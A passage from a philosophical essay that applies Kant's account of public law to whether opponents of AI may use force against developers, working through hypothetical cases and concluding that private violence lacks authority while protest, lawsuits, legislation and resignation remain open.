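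Ida also decides for everyone else how much danger is too much and what should happen to those who exceed it. The executive has been doing something similar, and the Kantian criticism of developers who set their own standards fully applies to him. But other people are no more subject to her judgment than to his, so although she may feel that this makes them even, overriding him only replaces one private decision with another.

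Many people will reject this result. If Ida really can save thousands of lives by killing one person, consequentialists will say she should, and some non-consequentialists will agree once the number is high enough. Kant's argument shows that the executive has no duty to let her do it, and that no one else has a duty to accept her decision as settling the matter. It doesn't show that these critics are wrong to care about the numbers.

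### Four situations

How firmly a Kantian can condemn Ida depends on the law governing the developer. Suppose a regulator in her country has tested the new model and licensed its release, and Ida is sure, correctly, that the testers missed something. She is in the same position as Ben when the judge disbelieved his witnesses. She may appeal, publish her findings or ask a court to cancel the licence, but she may not use force. If she does, she wrongs both the people she attacks and the public in whose name the regulator decided.

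This verdict is the firmest of the four. Its weakest premise is that the regulator made the decision itself. If the regulator has too few staff to run its own tests and simply accepts the company's results, the licence is a private judgment issued in the regulator's name. Ida then has a strong complaint against the regulator, but she doesn't acquire its powers, just as a lazy judge would not have given Clara the power to collect debts.

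Even with no regulator and no statutes on advanced AI, Ida may not use force if there is still an ordinary legislature and ordinary courts. A gap in the law usually means that lawmakers have failed in a duty, not that everyone is back in the state of nature. She can ask a judge to stop the training, as Anna could ask a judge about Henrik's explosives.

This argument is weak if no judge would hear Ida's case, and that might happen. Courts tend to require a specific injury to the person suing, and Ida fears that the model will injure everybody at a time she can't name. If every court turned her away for that reason, she would have no judge to decide whether the model threatened her. On Ripstein's reading of people without a common judge, she could then decide for herself whether she was under attack, and the company's guards could decide for themselves whether she was attacking them. A Kantian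 would have much less to say against her breaking into the machine room, though still a good deal against her killing a man in his bed.

Nadia, the teacher in Tunis, is in a different situation, because the developer is in California, where she has no vote. If she damaged the company's computers from Tunis, she would not be defying a decision made in her name, since nobody has made one. But she would be deciding alone for people in Lagos and Lima too, some of whom may be hoping for medicines that the model could help find. They have authorised neither her nor the company. So she would also do wrong, although the company's complaint against her would rest partly on laws she had no share in making.

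The weakest premise of that verdict is that Nadia's own government can speak for her. Tunisia can protest, sign treaties and raise the matter at the United Nations, but it can't make the United States do anything. If nobody listens, advising Nadia to go through her government is little different from advising her to put up with the danger.

In the last situation, an AI system is already hurting people. A hospital's ventilators begin to shut down, and Omar, a technician, sees that the cause is an AI system running on another firm's machines down the corridor. He may switch the machines off, whether or not the firm had a licence, and may push aside an operator who tries to stop him. This meets the tests for self-defence because the harm is under way, help would come too late, and Omar is willing to explain himself to a court. His permission ends when the ventilators are running again. It never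 covers force against the firm's owner, who is at home and isn't doing anything that force could stop.

The premise that the patients are under attack is doubtful. Kant's innate right protects people from one another's choices, and perhaps nobody chose this harm. If the system did something its makers never intended or foresaw, it may be more like a falling tree than a mugger. Omar would then be destroying an innocent firm's property out of necessity, and Kant holds that necessity doesn't make a wrong act right, even when a shipwrecked man pushes another off a plank to save his own life.

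A Kantian can reply that the machines' owner can't require other people to let the machines do damage. If Henrik's dog gets loose while he is out, Anna doesn't have to let it bite her. The reply seems sound, but Omar can use it only against complaints from the firm. If the only switch he can reach also cuts the power to another ward, he can't defend harming the patients there in the same way, because they have attacked nobody.

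### If the law lets people die

The hardest objection is that a duty to uphold public law can't bind people whom the law allows to be killed. Even Hobbes, who gave rulers almost unlimited authority, thought that no subject could give up the right to resist a man who comes to kill him. Kant's own reasoning appears to support the objection, since he argues that people have to live under public law because nobody's rights are secure without it. If lawmakers permit a company to build something that kills everyone, obedience will not have secured any rights, and there will be no public law left to uphold.

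Kant doesn't ask anybody to submit to being killed, which partly answers the objection. People keep the right to defend themselves against physical attack whatever the legislature has or hasn't done, and Omar's case shows that this includes attacks by machines. But the objection is about an earlier stage, when a danger is growing and no attack has begun.

At that stage, people disagree about whether the law is letting anyone die. Ida thinks the next model will kill her. A man with an incurable cancer thinks it may find him a treatment, and that every year of delay brings his death closer. If sincerely believing that lawmakers are letting you die releases you from the law, it releases both of them. He may attack the senator who wants to slow AI down, and she may attack the executive who wants to speed it up. Both would be fighting for their lives in good faith, like Eva and David on the dark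 path, except that there would be millions of people on each side.

A defender of Ida might appeal to the exception that lets Frida's neighbours take her to court. If AI developers answer to no court, perhaps Ida may force them to. But that exception would allow Ida at most to bring the executive before a judge, or to make the company admit inspectors independent of both her and the company. Someone who kills the executive has already decided the case and prevented him from arguing his side.

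These replies are good as long as the danger is in dispute, but they are weaker if it isn't. Suppose everyone, including the legislators, agrees that the model will kill all of humanity next spring, but the legislators have taken bribes and refuse to meet. Then no cancer patient has a claim on the other side. Kant's 1797 view implies that Ida still has no authority, just as Clara had none even when everybody knew that she never made mistakes.

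Kant's other remarks on living under bad laws don't help much in this case. He tells people to protest and wait for gradual reform, but nobody will be left to carry out the reform. Ben could live with a wrong verdict about 500 euros because he could appeal, complain and earn the money back. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* Kant softens the old saying that justice must be done though the world perish, taking it to mean that justice should reign even if all the rogues in the world perish from it. That leaves open what to say when most of the people who will perish are not rogues.

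A Kantian could claim that such a legislature has stopped being a public authority. Rulers who knowingly sell their people's lives look more like Kant's barbarism than like a government with a poor record on safety, and people under barbarism may use force to restore a common law. This is probably the best answer, but it brings back the question of who decides that a government has become barbaric, and people who are afraid of dying will not judge that patiently. If the answer fails, the remaining option is something like Korsgaard's good revolutionary, who acts without claiming a right to do so.

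Nobody is in that situation in 2026. Informed people disagree sharply about the danger, and legislators are considering several ways to deal with it. By the time everyone agrees, it may be too late, which is a powerful reason for lawmakers to act sooner. But Ida and the cancer patient can both give that reason for not waiting, so it can't settle which of them may use force.

### What opponents of AI may still do

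Very little of what opponents of AI do falls under Kant's prohibition. They can argue, and it sometimes works. Yudkowsky recalls telling supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centres that it wouldn't protect anyone from a data centre abroad. The supporters later added limits on chip exports, and according to the essay, his remark may have contributed.

Voters and their representatives can restrict AI developers by law as well as argue against them. In 2026 New York announced a moratorium on data centres, and many people in the technology industry reacted badly. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence, told The National (2026) that executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists. On Kant's view this is a mistake, because a legislature has an authority to limit what companies may build that private attackers lack. Lubrano warns that treating lawful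 critics as extremists could also drive more people towards violence.

People can go to court as well. Lubrano cites research suggesting that when nobody can trace a harm done by AI to a responsible person, the public directs its anger at whoever is most visible, such as a well-known chief executive. A court that could decide who is responsible and make them pay damages would give people a better way to act on that anger.

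Kant defends the freedom to complain, which covers marches, pickets and petitions. He would probably have disapproved of blocking a company's gate, because he permits complaints but not resistance. Still, a protester who sits down in the road, hurts nobody and accepts whatever sentence the court gives her is very different from a firebomber, because she leaves the final decision to a judge.

Finally, people can refuse to take part. An engineer can resign from a project she thinks too dangerous, as Kant's honest man refuses to give false evidence for his prince. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers who stay are right to say that those who quit will soon be replaced, whether or not this excuses staying. For Kant it wouldn't. An engineer needs no one's authority to decide what she will help to build, and she can decide without knowing whether her resignation will change anything.
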